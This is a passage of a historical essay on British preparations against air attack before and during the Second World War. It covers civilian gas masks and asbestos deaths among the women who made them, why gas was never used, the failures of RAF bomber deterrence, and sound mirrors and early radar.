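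Gas precautions also conflicted with blast precautions. A sealed room needs closed windows, and closed windows break more easily when a bomb explodes nearby. In November 1938 an MP suggested that leaving windows open, which he understood to be Berlin's policy, might be safer. Lloyd conceded that open casement windows are less likely to break, but he did not change the instructions.

Titmuss defends the early emphasis on gas. He argues that the public already associated air raids with gas, that it was sound judgement to teach people they could do a lot to protect themselves, and that it would have been poor tactics to alarm them about dangers against which the government had little to offer. This is a decent argument for making masks early, but a much weaker one for not studying what high explosive does to buildings, since officials could have done that without telling anybody.

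The masks did not use up the money for shelters either. Cancelling the £4 million programme would hardly have paid for bomb-proof shelters for the entire population, for which Hoare mentioned estimates of hundreds of millions of pounds. The money might well have paid for experiments on explosives or for more fire pumps, but there is no sign that the Treasury would have agreed to spend it that way.

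### The women who made the masks

The fibrous pads in the early civilian masks were 80 per cent wool and 20 per cent asbestos. Manufacturers replaced the asbestos wool with resin-treated wool sometime in 1940, but about 40 million masks containing asbestos had already been distributed, according to WW2 Civil Defence's summary of a 1989 Porton Down report.

Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that usually appears decades after exposure. *Mortality from mesothelioma of the pleura during 1968-78 in England and Wales* (Gardner, Acheson and Winter, 1982) compared mesothelioma deaths in each local authority with the number expected at national rates. The worst areas for men were mostly shipbuilding towns, while the worst for women were mostly places where factories had made gas masks.

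| Area | Women's deaths, 1968–78 | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Leyland | 4 | 0.2 |
| Blackburn | 6 | 1.1 |
| Nottingham | 13 | 2.7 |

Gardner and colleagues link three other areas to mask-making, two around Preston and one beside Nottingham. Including these brings the total to 38 deaths from 1968 to 1978, when about 6 were expected. They had no direct evidence that any particular woman had worked on masks, so some of the excess may have other causes. On the other hand, their figures exclude lung cancer and all deaths outside those years.

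Wignall and Fox made the link much firmer by following 500 women who had made gas masks during the war. Even among those who had done the work for less than a year, four died of mesothelioma, compared with an expected 0.1, and five died of lung cancer, compared with an expected 1.5.

It is less clear how many of these deaths the civilian programme caused. Civilian masks contained chrysotile (white asbestos), while service masks contained crocidolite (blue asbestos), which is more dangerous. In *Mortality of two groups of women who manufactured gas masks*, Acheson, Gardner and colleagues (1982) believed that the Blackburn workers had made civilian masks almost exclusively. Yet the mapping study, published the same year with two of the same authors, attributes the Blackburn cluster to crocidolite. Many of the deaths probably resulted from making service masks, which Britain would have needed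 even without a civilian programme.

### Why nobody dropped gas

Historians have offered several explanations for why gas was not used in the air war in Europe, and the best documented is fear of retaliation. In May 1942 Churchill, by then prime minister, threatened to use gas against military targets across Germany if Germany used it on the Soviet Union. In July 1944, with flying bombs landing on London, he considered using gas first and asked the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to study "in cold blood" whether to drench Germany with it. They worked out an attack that could put phosgene on twenty German cities or mustard gas on sixty, but advised against it.

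Schmidt sets out their reasons. They expected Germany to retaliate immediately, mainly against London, and perhaps to make Allied prisoners work in contaminated areas. They thought the Nazi regime could control its population under gas attack, but the British public might resent an ordeal its own government could have avoided. Gas might help break the German defences in France, but could also slow the Allied advance and turn local people against the Allies.

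These papers explain why Britain did not use gas in 1944, but they explain much less about why Germany did not use it in 1940, which is the question relevant to the masks. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000) finds that fear of retaliation significantly influenced at least the German armed forces. It also stresses supply, since many of the newest agents were not ready for delivery when the war began and raw materials grew scarcer. It adds that Germany's early victories with conventional weapons made gas look unnecessary.

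In 1938 the ARP Department assumed that a quarter of the enemy's bomb load would be gas. In 1939 the Air Ministry forecast 700 tons of bombs a day, which would have meant 175 tons of gas. Britain's own plants were making 20 tons of mustard gas a week in 1936, and at that rate they would have needed almost nine weeks to supply one day's attack. Germany had a larger chemical industry, but a campaign on the forecast scale would probably have strained it too.

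Historians disagree about how much shortages mattered to the Allies. Edward Spiers, a historian of chemical weapons, considers lack of preparedness a principal reason the main belligerents didn't use gas. Schmidt replies that no shortage would have stopped the Allies if the military situation had required it. But he also doubts that their stocks in 1944 were large enough for the attack the Chiefs of Staff had described.

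Legro's best-known explanation is a different one, military culture, which he set out in his 1995 book *Cooperation Under Fire*. He argues that armed services have settled ideas about how to win wars and neglect weapons that don't fit those ideas, even when using them might help. The events of July 1944 are consistent with this, since a politician pressed for gas and the officers resisted. Schmidt thinks the Chiefs may have exaggerated their readiness while arguing against an attack, because they wanted to keep gas out of the war. But their written objections were practical and might have persuaded officers from any military tradition.

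The evidence for legal and moral restraint is mixed. Britain, France and Germany all promised in 1939 to observe the Geneva Protocol, the treaty against using gas in war, but none trusted the others to do so. Churchill called it absurd to consider morality in the matter, since both sides were already bombing cities, which people had once thought a crime. Disapproval of gas may have had more effect earlier, by limiting how far governments prepared. Until war broke out, for instance, British officials prohibited tests in which people breathed toxic substances.

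The masks themselves may also have deterred gas attacks, since a gas raid achieves less when most people in a city have masks, and an attacker may prefer to load high explosive. Home Office officials believed that Britain was ahead of other European countries in gas defence, and *The Expected Attack* adds that the enemy no doubt knew it, but this is an assumption about German thinking. Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia and Japan's in China fit the mask theory and the retaliation theory equally well, because the victims had little protection and little ability to reply in kind. Schmidt's account of the 1944 debate doesn't include German civilians' masks among the reasons for not using gas on German cities.

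Retaliation and supply seem enough to explain why Germany did not gas British cities. The masks may have helped a little.

### Insurance or deterrent

Whether an unused gas mask was a success depends on what it was for. As insurance, a mask limits the harm if an attack comes, even if the enemy does not know it exists, so details such as correct sizes and masks for babies matter. Masks help deter an attack only if the enemy knows about them and believes they would make the attack less effective.

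German planning papers would be the best evidence of whether the masks deterred gas attacks. The masks were a deterrent if German officers considered gassing British cities and rejected the idea because the population had masks. If the officers rejected it because they feared British gas or had too little of their own, the masks were insurance that was never needed.

Changes in behaviour are a weaker test. According to surveys that Fridlund reports, about three in four Londoners carried their masks at the start of the war, but only about one in ten did in the summer of 1941. No gas attack followed. But most people who had stopped carrying a mask still had one at home, where they would have been during a night raid.

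Masks could also have supported deterrence by making Britain's own threats more credible. A government whose people can survive a gas attack has less to fear from using gas first. But the masks cannot have removed that fear, because in 1944 the Chiefs of Staff still cited the British public's likely reaction as a reason not to do so.

Buying the masks was reasonable insurance. Italy had just used gas, Germany had the industry to make it, and a mask cost two shillings. Making 40 million masks took 80 weeks, so a government that waited for the first gas bomb would have left most of its people unprotected for many months. Germany never dropped gas on Britain, so the masks were useful only if they helped to deter a gas attack or steadied people who expected one. The evidence for deterrence is thin. The effect on morale is hard to judge, since some people took comfort from the masks and others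 found them frightening.

Production of civilian masks stopped at the end of 1944, but from the beginning of 1946 the Blackburn factory took apart, disinfected and reconditioned babies' helmets and children's masks for the government's emergency reserve. Hansard (1947) gives an estimated cost of £30,000 for the first full financial year.

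## The RAF bomber force as a deterrent

Masks could at best make an attack on Britain less rewarding. To prevent an attack, British governments of the 1930s relied mainly on bombers. They hoped Germany would not attack if it expected the RAF to damage German cities as much as German aircraft could damage London. RAF officers had developed the doctrine behind this force about ten years before the German threat emerged, with France in mind as the potential enemy.

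### Many bombers and few fighters

Hugh Trenchard, who headed the RAF from 1919 to 1929, wanted to spend as little as possible on defence. At a staff meeting in July 1923 he argued that the nation that could stand being bombed longest would win, and that the French would probably give in first. He therefore preferred four more bomber squadrons to four more fighter squadrons, since shooting down a few French aircraft would have very little effect. One officer objected that a French squadron that sent out twelve aircraft and got four back would lose heart. Trenchard agreed and added that casualties affected the French more than the British, but he kept the policy. *The Prewar Development of British and American Doctrine and Airpower* quotes the exchange.

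In March 1924 the Air Staff set out the doctrine in a memorandum. It chose to attack the enemy nation from the start rather than attack airfields first to win some superiority, though it admitted that military history seemed to favour starting with the airfields. It wanted as many bombers as possible, and as few fighters as public opinion and the defence of vital places would allow. In 1928 Trenchard told the heads of the army and navy that an air force could defeat a country without first defeating its armed forces. He thought it wrong to bomb a city only to terrorise the inhabitants but legitimate to frighten munitions workers into staying away from work, a distinction that would have been hard to keep from the air.

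The case against fighters was stronger than it looks now. *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, a chapter of the RAF's official history, points out that nowhere in England was more than twenty minutes' flight from the coast, and that a fighter might spend ten of those minutes climbing. Without early warning, only fighters already in the air could meet the bombers. Standing patrols over every likely target would have required so many fighters that Britain could have afforded no bombers and few guns, tanks or ships. Bombing the enemy's country looked like a cheaper way to reduce the attack.

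The other half of the doctrine, that bombing would break a nation's will, rested on much less evidence. RAF officers often claimed that the effect of bombing on morale was twenty times its material effect, though it is hard to see how anyone could have measured this. According to *Air Power and the Origins of Deterrence Theory before 1939* (Overy, 1992), the Air Ministry told the other services in 1928 that civilian morale was far more likely to collapse than a disciplined army's. If this was true, Britain had more to fear from a bombing exchange than most countries, because London was the largest city in Europe. Trenchard was confident that the French would crack first, but he had little basis for this beyond his opinion of them.

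The Air Staff did little to test any of this. Robertson (1998), in *The Development of Royal Air Force Strategic Bombing Doctrine between the Wars*, describes large exercises held between 1927 and 1935. Most were meant to test whether the RAF could force an enemy onto the defensive by bombing, and the Air Staff took the results as confirmation although the exercises had many faults. It drew similar encouragement from bombing tribesmen in the Middle East, who had no aircraft and almost no means of retaliating. In the entrance examination for the RAF's staff college, examiners regularly asked for the correct air policy and wanted one answer, an offensive against enemy morale, so the college was selecting officers for their agreement with a theory they would later have to check.

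### Parity or superiority

In 1934, after governments failed to agree on a ban on bombers, Britain began to expand the RAF to counter Germany. Overy describes a disagreement at the highest level, lasting until 1938, over how large a deterrent force had to be. The government at first wanted parity with any major air power within reach of London. By 1938 the RAF was asking for an overwhelming advantage, arguing that only a much stronger force would make Germany hesitate and that Britain would need the same force if deterrence failed.

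The first expansion scheme, of July 1934, was mostly for show. It spent nearly everything on front-line squadrons and only £1.2 million over five years on reserves. A ministerial committee believed that announcing a substantial increase would by itself deter Germany. Nash, in *Fit For Purpose?*, a history of Bomber Command's training, notes that 22 of the 39 bomber squadrons were to fly the Hawker Hart, a light bomber. Twelve Harts cost £245,000, while twelve of the longer-range Virginia cost £375,000. A squadron of either counted the same in the total, but only a bomber with enough range could threaten Germany.

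The British announcement of 1934 did not visibly deter Hitler, who responded by speeding up German rearmament. In March 1935 he told visiting British ministers that his air force was already as strong as Britain's and would grow to match France's. The official history estimates that Germany then had at most 1,000 operational aircraft, while the RAF had at least 3,000 including reserves. The Air Staff maintained, correctly, that the RAF was still stronger, but the Cabinet preferred to believe Hitler. Within two months of his claim, its next scheme set a target of 1,512 front-line aircraft at home by March 1937, to match the 1,500 that it attributed to France and now expected of Germany.

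Parity was also a poor measure of a threat. It compared only front-line aircraft and left out reserves, bomb loads and the distance to the target. Germany had no target quite like London. The Air Staff thought the Ruhr, the industrial region in western Germany, was the only real equivalent, so equal air forces would not have threatened the two countries equally. In 1936 the Air Staff began to move away from counting aircraft and specified large bombers that would give Britain an advantage in range and load, but these were years from service. In September 1939 the RAF had 1,476 front-line aircraft at home, and Germany had 3,609.

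### What the bombers could do in 1939

Overy argues that deterrence requires an enemy to believe that the threatened attack is technically possible and would do unacceptable damage, and that the government making the threat would carry it out. The RAF of the 1930s was weak on both counts.

By 1939 the RAF's bombers had improved a great deal. The newest bomber of 1934, the Heyford, could carry 1,500 pounds of bombs on a round trip of 749 miles. The Wellington of 1939 could carry 4,500 pounds for 1,200 miles. But Overy finds that too few bombers had a useful range or load, and that from British bases they could reach little beyond north-west Germany.

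Finding the target was a bigger problem. In the late 1920s someone asked Arthur Tedder, who later directed the RAF's training, how bomber crews would do it, and he replied, "You tell me!" For most of the 1930s the RAF left navigation to pilots and trained them poorly for it. In his report for 1938 Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, the head of Bomber Command, complained of "phenomenally slow progress" in navigation training and blamed ignorance and reactionary attitudes among senior officers. Nash finds this somewhat ironic, because Ludlow-Hewitt himself resisted giving navigation to specialists. Six bombers set out on the first night of the war, and none found its target.

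In 1937 the RAF also tested how well its crews could hit a target once they had found it. It parked 30 obsolete aircraft inside a circle 1,000 yards across, and Bomber Command attacked them for a week from high and low level. The bombs destroyed 2 aircraft, damaged 11 beyond repair, left 6 damaged but repairable and missed the other 11. Destroying or irreparably damaging 13 of 30 aircraft was a poor result for a week of attacks on stationary targets, though it would have been a fair one for an afternoon. Over a week, an enemy would have had time to disperse or replace its aircraft.

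Senior airmen concluded from bombing tests in these years that airfields were poor targets and that bombers should attack industry instead. This was partly sensible, since a factory is larger than a parked aircraft and stays in one place, but crews still had to find it. In May 1938 the Assistant Chief of the Air Staff conceded that bombing accuracy in the previous year's home defence exercise had been very poor, probably because crews had failed to identify their targets.

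In the same year the head of Bomber Command asserted that 300 medium bombers could paralyse the heavy industry of the Ruhr in two weeks by flying 1,500 sorties (flights by single aircraft). Even if every sortie had carried the Wellington's bomb load of 4,500 pounds, the bombers would have dropped about 3,000 tons. German aircraft dropped roughly twelve times as much on Britain in 1940 without paralysing British industry.

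The first large raid on the Ruhr came on the night of 15 May 1940. *Understanding Optimism* (Wang, 2026), a thesis on Churchill and early British bombing, reports that the crews of 24 of the 96 bombers claimed to have found their targets and that 16 bombers dropped no bombs. For another year the RAF kept relying largely on what its crews said they had hit.

In 1941 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's friend and scientific adviser, had these claims checked. David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, compared them with 633 photographs of targets, according to Fandom's *Butt Report*. His report, circulated on 18 August, found that on night raids in June and July, only one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany as a whole and one in ten over the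 Ruhr. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen at new moon.

Five miles was a generous standard, because a circle with that radius covers nearly 80 square miles. At the rate for the Ruhr, only 150 of the 1,500 sorties promised in 1938 would have come that close. The comparison is rough, since the photographs came only from night raids, which the RAF had adopted after heavy losses by day. But the navigation problem was known before the Second World War. In September 1917 Lord Tiverton, a naval air officer, reported that when five squadrons set out for one target, four might bomb four different villages, honestly believing they had found the target.

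### Would Britain have carried out the threat?

The RAF had no settled list of targets for most of the period in which it was supposed to be deterring Germany. The Air Ministry did not tell Bomber Command to draw up detailed plans until December 1937. The resulting Western Air Plans included airfields, railways, canals, battleships, factories and forests, and there was no agreement on what to attack until the end of 1938. Without a target list, the Air Staff could not work out how much damage it was threatening.

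Some officers in the Air Ministry wanted to plan a first strike on Germany. Ministers refused because they did not want to lose the moral advantage of being attacked first. Bomber Command therefore had to prepare to retaliate after a German knock-out blow, which made it, in intention, an early second-strike force.

The government also never described the retaliation. Neville Chamberlain, prime minister from May 1937, announced the growth of the RAF but repeatedly called for restraint in bombing, and told the Commons in April 1939 that deliberate attacks on civilians were against international law. Overy thinks public dread of war left him little choice, since ministers had to sound high-minded at home and threatening abroad. J. M. Spaight, a British writer on air strategy, thought the democracies would have to become "almost bloody-minded" to be safe. They did not do so before the war, and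 Bomber Command remained under orders to avoid civilians until Germany bombed Rotterdam in May 1940.

### Why Germany was not deterred

German officers had a lower opinion of strategic bombing than British officers did. The war manual of the Luftwaffe, the German air force, forbade terror attacks on cities, and its planners thought aircraft were most useful in support of armies. Their surveys in 1939 found that the Luftwaffe could not mount a serious strategic campaign against Britain, although it had the best bombers in the world, and they could not believe the RAF would do better. They were also fairly confident that the anti-aircraft defences they had been building since 1937 would discourage an attacker. Hitler knew that Britain lacked an effective bomber force, and he took more notice of the Western navies and of the French and Soviet armies.

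British officers reached the opposite judgement in much the same way. The RAF existed to bomb an enemy's cities and industry, so they assumed that the Luftwaffe did too. Neither Britain nor France realised before the war that the Luftwaffe was mainly a tactical force. In February 1937 the Air Staff predicted that a German air offensive in 1939 would do ten times as much damage as one in 1937. Lord Chatfield, the head of the navy, was the only one of the Chiefs of Staff to object that this made no sense when the government was spending so much on defence.

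Each air force had used itself as a model for the other. The German planners were more accurate because they had a more realistic view of what their own bombers could do.

According to Overy, the fear of retaliation that helped keep Germany from using gas rested partly on a mistake. By 1939 Germany was well ahead in chemical weapons, but German intelligence did not know this and assumed that the Western powers had larger stocks and could deliver them. Germany was therefore restrained partly by a British capability it overestimated, while it discounted the bombers that Britain advertised.

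### The effect at Munich

In September 1938 Britain and France agreed at Munich that Germany could take part of Czechoslovakia, and fear of bombing was one reason. Shortly before the conference General Edmund Ironside wrote in his diary that exposing Britain to a German air attack would be suicide. *The Prewar Development of British and American Doctrine and Airpower* holds that the RAF's belief in a sudden German attack strongly influenced the gloomy forecasts that Chamberlain used to win over his Cabinet. The Air Ministry concluded that September that the fear of such an attack was unwarranted, but this did not undo the impression left by its earlier estimates.

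Overy points out that, despite this fear, Britain and France would both have gone to war on 28 September if Germany had seized Czech territory by force. Chamberlain also had other reasons to avoid war, including an army with little to send to the Continent and threats to the empire from Japan and Italy. The air forecasts probably made him willing to concede more for peace and helped him persuade his colleagues. It is much less clear that accurate forecasts would have led him to refuse the bargain.

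The Luftwaffe had thus acted as a deterrent, though not an entirely intended one, and President Franklin Roosevelt was impressed enough to call for a large American air force. The deterrent failed in September 1939, when the Western powers declared war over Poland. Hitler had expected their fear of bombing, together with his pact with the Soviet Union, to keep them out.

### The turn toward fighters

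In 1937 the government began to give more weight to defence. That June it asked Sir Thomas Inskip, the Minister for the Co-ordination of Defence, to review the cost of rearmament. According to Peden's *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities*, Inskip concluded in December that protecting the United Kingdom against air attack and protecting its trade routes should come first, and helping European allies last. He said that the RAF's role was not to deliver an early knock-out blow but "to prevent the Germans from knocking us out".

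The review had a spending limit of £1,500 million for all the armed services over five years. In February 1938 Inskip reported that their plans would cost almost £2,000 million. His Cabinet paper, *Defence Expenditure in Future Years* (1938), compares three schemes for the air force at home. Scheme F was the programme approved in 1936, Scheme J was what the Air Ministry wanted, and Scheme K was a cheaper version of J.

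| | Scheme F | Scheme J | Scheme K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line fighters | 420 | 532 | 532 |
| Front-line bombers | 1,022 | 1,442 | 1,350 |
| Bombers per fighter | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Total air force cost over five years (£ million) | 467.5 | 650 | 567.5 |

The change looks small on these figures, and Scheme K had slightly more bombers per fighter than the programme it was to replace. The new priority is clearer in what the Air Ministry cut to save money. It removed 92 bombers from Scheme J but no fighters, and it reduced war reserves from sixteen weeks to about nine but left those of the fighter squadrons intact.

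Scheme K also shows how hard it was to match Germany's bomber numbers. The Air Ministry chose a target of 1,350 bombers because it expected Germany to have that many in the summer of 1938. Britain would not have had that many, with full crews and reserves, until 1941, and Inskip's paper forecast that the German force would be considerably larger by then.

*The Prewar Development of British and American Doctrine and Airpower* attributes the preference for fighters to cost, because they were cheaper than bombers and few people firmly believed in air defence. Overy puts more weight on the government's realisation that defence was becoming possible, which owed much to radar. These explanations are fairly compatible, since a shortage of money meant something had to be cut and the prospect of a working defence made ministers willing to cut bombers. The Air Staff accepted the change grudgingly.

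Inskip also argued that Britain's economic stability deterred attackers more than anything else did, because they would have to expect a long war, and that visible signs of strain would destroy this effect. A speaker in the Commons debate of 7 March 1938 made the same case and added that recent experience gave little support to the theory of the sudden blow (Hansard, 1938). Britain could at least carry out the threat of a long war, since blockade and endurance had helped to win the previous one. But relying on economic stability also gave the government a reason to rearm slowly. Peden thinks ministers would probably have taken greater economic risks in 1938 if they had known that war would come in September 1939.

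The financial limit did not last. Days after Germany occupied Austria in March 1938, the Cabinet approved the Air Ministry's larger scheme on a faster timetable. After Munich it ordered more fighters, but by lengthening the contracts, which left monthly production unchanged.

The British government was now betting that its own people could survive an air attack, while still hoping that Germans could not. Officials explained away this contradiction by claiming that the German character was fragile, much as Trenchard had done with the French.

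### What the doctrine left behind

The bomber force failed as a deterrent, but building it left Britain with several things it needed in the war. One was the RAF itself. The army and navy tried repeatedly in the 1920s to take back their aircraft, and Trenchard used the promise of strategic bombing to justify a separate service. Mahoney (2018) argues in *Trenchard's Doctrine* that Trenchard's most important work was organisational. He created a cadet college, a staff college and a body of career officers with a common outlook. The men he promoted included Hugh Dowding, who commanded the fighters in 1940.

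The doctrine only partly explains this. Robertson shows that Trenchard defended the RAF in its first years largely by offering to police the empire more cheaply than the army could. The RAF might have survived on that work alone, though probably as a smaller force with a weaker claim to funding once rearmament began.

The aircraft industry benefited too. In the lean years the Air Ministry spread its few orders across many firms to keep them in business. Britain produced 158 aircraft in April 1938, and by the outbreak of war it was producing nearly 800 a month, as many as Germany. The Air Staff had also insisted on waiting for modern designs rather than buying large numbers of old ones sooner. France took the quicker course in 1933–35, and by 1938 its air force was full of aircraft unfit to fight the Luftwaffe.

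The heavy bombers are the clearest case of a preparation that had to start early. Before rearmament, a heavy bomber normally took eight years to get from specification to service. The Air Staff specified new heavy bombers in 1936 and chose them as the standard type in 1938, and four-engined bombers began to arrive in 1941. The Halifax was one of the bombers specified in 1936, and the Lancaster, which did much of the later bombing of Germany, was developed directly from another. If Britain had waited to learn from the war what it needed, it would probably have had few of these bombers until the war was nearly over.

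The RAF, however, neglected attacks on the battlefield in support of troops. The Air Staff regarded these as a misuse of bombers, and said so again in November 1939, just after Germany had used aircraft in this way in Poland. When a British armoured division asked for such support in France in 1940, the RAF objected that it was impracticable and unnecessary. The RAF had to learn to provide it later, with heavy losses, in North Africa.

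Wang argues that British optimism about bombing was not irrational, given the theory and technology of the time. This is a reasonable defence of the belief that bombers would one day be powerful and of the decision to order better ones, but a weaker defence of the RAF's failure to find out what its existing bombers could do. Photographing targets and timing flights between towns would have cost little, and the RAF had fifteen years of peace to do it.

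### Theory ahead of technology

Overy attributes the failure to the theory of deterrence being developed before there were weapons that could do what it required. By 1939 British and American airmen were already discussing most of what later strategists would discuss: whether to strike first or retaliate, whether to aim at the enemy's forces or at cities and industry, and how much superiority was enough.

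In 1948 American deterrence still depended partly on ordinary bombing, because the United States had only seven atomic bombs and a team of 24 men needed two days to assemble each one. Overy regards the mid-1950s as in many ways a more important turning point than 1945, because the hydrogen bomb, better missiles and large stockpiles then made the threatened damage overwhelming. The bombing of Hamburg, Dresden and Hiroshima had already shown that democracies were willing to bomb cities.

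## Sound mirrors, radar and British fighter control

When the British government began to favour fighters in 1937, it was relying on an air defence system that officers had been building, with long interruptions, for twenty years. A fighter is useful only if somebody finds the bomber and directs the pilot to it in time. Radar made it possible to find bombers well out to sea, but the RAF had started working on how to direct pilots long before radar existed.

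### A network built against France

Major General Edward Ashmore took command of London's air defences at the end of July 1917. He placed a belt of guns 25 miles east of the city, with a zone for fighters behind it, and improved the telephone lines between ground observers and his operations centre, where staff plotted raids on a large map. According to Jordan's *The Air Defence of Great Britain*, a report could reach the centre within a minute, and fighters could be in the air five minutes later. Judkins's *Sound and fury* describes how wireless operators gave further warning by listening to the raiders' radio traffic. Alexander's *‘Despised and Neglected’?* reports that the defences shot down six Gothas on 19 May 1918 and that the night raids stopped.

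The government then dismantled most of this. *Retrenchment and Air Defence*, a chapter of Basil Collier's official history of home defence, records that London had no guns or searchlights in position by the end of 1920. Rebuilding began in 1922, with France as the supposed enemy. Hardly anyone in government expected a war with France, but planners needed a standard to measure the defences against, and France had about 300 bombers and 300 fighters within reach of London. The nearest British equivalent was a force of fewer than forty aircraft.

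In February 1923 a joint committee of the Air Ministry and the War Office, under Air Commodore J. M. Steel and Colonel W. H. Bartholomew, produced a plan based on Ashmore's. Fighters would meet the bombers in a zone fifteen miles deep, curving round London from Cambridgeshire to Salisbury Plain. Alexander explains that planners left about 35 miles between this zone and the coast to give fighters waiting on the ground time to take off and climb to 14,000 feet after observers on the coast had seen the raid. A bomber flying at 100 miles an hour would take 21 minutes to cross the gap. With more warning, fighters could have operated further forward.

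A second committee, under Major General C. F. Romer, worked out the reporting system in 1924. It recommended a civilian Observer Corps, whose posts would telephone sightings to a local centre with a direct line to headquarters. Posts near a fighter sector, an area that one or two squadrons defended, also had a line to that sector's headquarters, which saved time.

The RAF tested the system in regular exercises. Alexander reports that fighters intercepted half of the raids in 1927, that only nine of 57 day raids got past the defences in 1928, and that in 1931 fighters starting from the ground intercepted 83 per cent of day raids on London and 46 per cent of night raids. These figures probably overstate the system's effectiveness. Fighters did well in clear weather but badly when cloud hid the bombers, and intercepting a bomber in an exercise is much easier than shooting one down.

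Much of the planned network also did not yet exist. In 1923 the government had wanted 52 squadrons as quickly as possible, but it later postponed completion to 1936 and then to 1938. By the spring of 1932 there were 42 squadrons, but the part-time units that were to man the guns and searchlights had only about a third of the people they would need in war. In 1928 the Observer Corps had four of its eighteen groups.

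When Germany replaced France as the expected enemy, Britain's air defences faced the wrong way. In January 1935, a committee under Air Marshal Sir Robert Brooke-Popham proposed extending the defended zone from Portsmouth, round London, to the Tees in north-east England. The plan required 456 guns and 2,160 searchlights, up from 218 and 624 in the old plan, and the Cabinet approved only part of the first stage. But the RAF could keep its reporting procedures, control rooms and the people who knew how to run them, because this general air-defence capacity was useful against bombers from any country.

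### Sound mirrors

Ground observers could not report a raid until they saw or heard it, usually as it crossed the coast. The army tried to get earlier warning with sound mirrors, concave concrete surfaces that focused the noise of distant engines on a listener or microphone. *The 200 Foot Sound Mirror* (Bowdler, 1999) dates the first concrete mirror to April 1915. A mirror focuses sound well only if it is several times wider than the wavelength. Much of an aircraft's noise is low in pitch, and a note of 100 cycles a second has a wavelength of about eleven feet, so a dish fifteen feet across was too small to focus it well.

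The Royal Engineers therefore had a 200-foot curved wall built at Denge, on the Kent coast, in 1929 and 1930. Twenty microphones stood five feet apart along the line where the wall focused the sound. When a low note moved the needle of a meter in the listening chamber, the operator listened to the signal to check it. Smaller dishes nearby were then supposed to follow the aircraft more precisely.

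In 1928 planners estimated that the wall would detect aircraft 25 miles away and give ten minutes' warning, which is correct for a bomber flying at 150 miles an hour. At 250 miles an hour, which new monoplane bombers would soon reach, the warning would be only six minutes. Officers also arrived at six minutes after trials of a similar wall on Malta in September 1935.

The useful warning was shorter still, because sound takes about two minutes to travel 25 miles. A bomber flying at 250 miles an hour comes about eight miles closer in that time, so an operator who heard it at the limit of the mirror's range had only about four minutes left. Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections* puts the warning at under four minutes, too short to get a squadron into position. Staff also had to pass on the report, which may have taken five minutes for the big mirrors in 1933, according to an estimate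 cited in Airminded's *The widening margin*.

The mirrors performed unevenly in the field. Kent County Council's *Sound Mirror* gives their range as only 8 to 15 miles. Jordan notes that in the 1934 exercises they located every raid sent against the areas they covered, but at such varied distances that fighters sometimes had little time to take off. In the same exercises, three out of five night bombers got through to London. Wind and traffic noise interfered with listening, and by early 1932 builders had put up about eighty houses near the Denge wall. One officer worried that the nearby holiday camp might start a band. On Malta, friendly aircraft drowned out those the operators were listening for.

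The RAF's home defence command asked in 1927 for mirrors round the British coast. The government agreed in principle the next year, but wanted more experiments before it paid for the mirrors. The authorities approved a first group along the Thames Estuary and bought land, but construction never started because by then radar looked much better. The Air Ministry stopped work on the mirrors in 1935, and the Royal Engineers ended the remaining research in May 1939.

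The insistence on trials had kept the loss small. The Denge wall was expected to cost £2,000, and the Malta wall cost £4,400. Bowdler also credits the mirrors with helping to establish the later warning system, because by 1934 their readings went automatically to a control room at West Hythe, which had telephone links to air defence headquarters. This was useful practice in handling reports from beyond the range of sight, although the Observer Corps had already used the telephone in a similar way.

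### The death ray and the Daventry test

Several people concluded in 1934 that scientists should take a fresh look at air defence. A. P. Rowe, an assistant in the Air Ministry's research directorate, went through its files and concluded that nobody had worked with scientists on early warning, an overstatement given the work on sound mirrors. H. E. Wimperis, the ministry's Director of Scientific Research, proposed a new committee. Henry Tizard, who already headed the Aeronautical Research Committee, chaired it, and people soon called it the Tizard Committee. It first met on 28 January 1935.

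Wimperis wanted the committee to consider, among other things, whether radiation could stop an aircraft's engine, set off its bombs or harm its crew. Newspapers called this a "death ray". He put the question to Robert Watson-Watt, a radio scientist at the National Physical Laboratory. Watson-Watt had his assistant Arnold Wilkins calculate how much radio power it would take to heat eight pints of water from 98 to 105 degrees Fahrenheit from a few miles away. Eight pints is roughly the volume of blood in a human body, and a body temperature of 105 degrees is a dangerous fever.

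A rough calculation shows why the answer was no. Heating that much water by seven degrees takes about 74,000 joules, or some 120 watts for ten minutes. Suppose the pilot is 5 kilometres away and absorbs all the radiation that falls on one square metre. A transmitter radiating equally in all directions would spread its power over a sphere of 314 million square metres, so it would need nearly 40 billion watts. Concentrating the beam a hundredfold would still leave about 400 million watts, thousands of times the output of a broadcasting station of the time. The beam would also have to follow the pilot for ten minutes, during which a bomber at 200 miles an hour flies 33 miles, and the aircraft's metal would shield him.

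Watson-Watt reported that the ray would not work, but that radio might detect and locate aircraft, according to *Disarmament and Rearmament*, the next chapter of the official history. Detection takes far less power than the ray would have because a receiver can amplify a very faint echo. He was already measuring the height of the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, by timing the return of short radio pulses. The delay of an echo gives an aircraft's distance in the same way. Radio waves travel about 186,000 miles a second, so an echo from an aircraft 60 miles away comes back in about two-thirds of a thousandth of a second.

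The committee needed money, and the request went to Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, then responsible for RAF research. Dowding first wanted evidence that an aircraft would reflect a measurable echo. Watson-Watt's team had no suitable pulse transmitter, so on 26 February 1935 it used the continuous beam of the radio station at Daventry in the Midlands and put an improvised receiver about six miles away. A Heyford bomber flew back and forth at 6,000 feet, though not quite along the middle of the beam as planned. One of its four runs was disappointing, but on the other three the observers easily made out echoes at up to eight miles.

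Eight miles was no farther than a sound mirror could detect an aircraft, and a continuous beam could not show how far away the aircraft was. The test answered only Dowding's question, but the rest depended on it. Engineers knew how to build pulse transmitters, raise their power and improve the aerials, while sound mirrors would always be limited by the speed of sound.

Dowding recommended a larger grant than the committee had first proposed, and the researchers set up an experimental station at Orfordness on the Suffolk coast. In a demonstration that July, they easily followed an aircraft to 25 miles, and experienced observers could see echoes at 35 or 40 miles. They also detected aircraft outside the demonstration, which made the result harder to dismiss as a trick. In *British Radar in WW2*, Watson-Watt dates the first photographic record of an aircraft echo to 24 July 1935, less than five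 months after Daventry.

### Deploying an imperfect set

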